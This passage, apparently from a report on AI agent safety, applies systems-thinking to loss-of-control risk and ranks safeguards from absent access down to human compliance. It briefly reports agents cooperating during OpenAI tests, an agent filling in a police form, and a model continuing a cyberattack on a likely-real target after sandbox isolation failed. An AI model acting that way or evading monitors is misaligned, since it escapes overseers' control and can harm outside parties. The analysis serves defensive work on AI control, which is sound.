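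Leveson's systems approach raises a different difficulty, because dependable components can still form a dangerous system. Dobbe gives Leveson's first lesson as "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Dobbe's example is crime-prediction software. Its developers can correct the model for bias, but if the police use it in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model. Conversely, an unreliable component may be safe. When the virtual machine around Claude Cowork failed to start, users were annoyed, but the agent could not act.

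Leveson's method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a correct model of the process. Accidents often happen because the controller's model is wrong. In early July, OpenAI's staff had everything except a correct model. They could see the alerts and stop the tests, but they did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating.

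*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied this approach to an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Working from public documents, the researchers found several weaknesses that a ranking of safeguards would miss:

- A monitor with a 30-minute delay can work as designed and still be too slow for an agent that acts in minutes.
- The documents describe sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands, but do not identify who writes the policy that each one enforces.
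- Reviewers check each change to the code, but nobody is responsible for the combined effect of many small changes.
- The documents name someone who may widen an agent's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it.

The study also lists as a hazard any mismatch between safeguards and the model's actual capability or autonomy. By that definition, upgrading a model can make an unchanged safeguard inadequate.

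The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might find different hazards, and gaps in public documents may not be gaps in practice. The systems approach is better than a ranking at finding what needs protection, but a company cannot use it to decide which of two safeguards to trust more. If the company has decided that an agent must never contact an outside address, it still has to choose between removing the connection, filtering it and telling the agent not to use it, and a ranking is more useful for that choice.

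### An order by dependence

Ranking agent safeguards by what has to go right for each one to work can avoid some of the failed assumptions. The order below is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| What success depends on | Examples | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of access | A credential the agent does not have; an environment with no network device | Someone grants the access, or the agent finds another route |
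| Correct software | Sandbox, egress control, CaMeL's policy checks | The software has a flaw, a wrong setting or a gap in its policy |
| Another model's judgement | Classifier, automated monitor | The model misjudges the action or never sees it |
| The agent's own disposition | Trained restraint, rules in the system prompt | The agent misreads its situation or reasons its way past the rule |
| Human compliance | Usage policy, approval of each command | People evade the rule or stop reading the requests |

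The order reflects how well an operator can check a safeguard without trusting a model's behaviour, and how little a new version of the agent affects it. An administrator can list an agent's credentials whichever model is running. Operators can also inspect software, although a more skilled agent will find more of its flaws. A classifier has to be measured again whenever the agent changes, but it is separate from the agent, whereas a disposition is part of the agent and changes with it.

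The order places several safeguards differently from the engineering ladder. It separates instructions to an agent from instructions to a person, and it divides monitoring by whether software, a model or a human makes the decision. Capability limits are harder to place, because a limit belongs beside missing access if the agent lacks the skill but depends on the agent's disposition if training has only suppressed it.

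The ranking is least certain in its bottom two places. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, while Siren's rules kept many agents inside the sandbox. These results measure different things, and a manager's approval of one clearly described payment may well be more dependable than an agent's restraint.

The order reflects how far an operator should depend on each safeguard, and disposition comes low in it. OpenAI would presumably object, because its safety documentation for Astra calls alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, the company's "primary lever" for prevention. One good reason for this view is that a well-disposed agent may hold back in a situation that no policy or filter covers, as Claude Haiku 4.5 should have done before it filled in the police form. That breadth is a reason for developers to invest heavily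 in disposition, but a safeguard that applies everywhere can still be less certain to work in any one situation.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests provide a counterexample. Isolation, which depends on correct software and settings, failed in all the incidents because the test machines were connected to the internet. Lu and Bengio point out that an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one recognised this and stopped. In the newer model's run, a safeguard near the bottom of the order worked after isolation, which is near the top, had failed.

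One success by the newer model does not change the ranking, because the model stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of Anthropic's reruns. Isolation would have worked half the time even if half of all the test environments had been open to the internet by mistake.

The counterexample does expose a weakness in the words "correct software". If a sandbox counts as correct until it fails, no failure can prove the ranking wrong, and the ranking gives an operator no help beforehand. Isolation should keep its high rank only when the sandbox has passed a check that does not rely on the agent, such as the connection check that Anthropic now requires before every evaluation.
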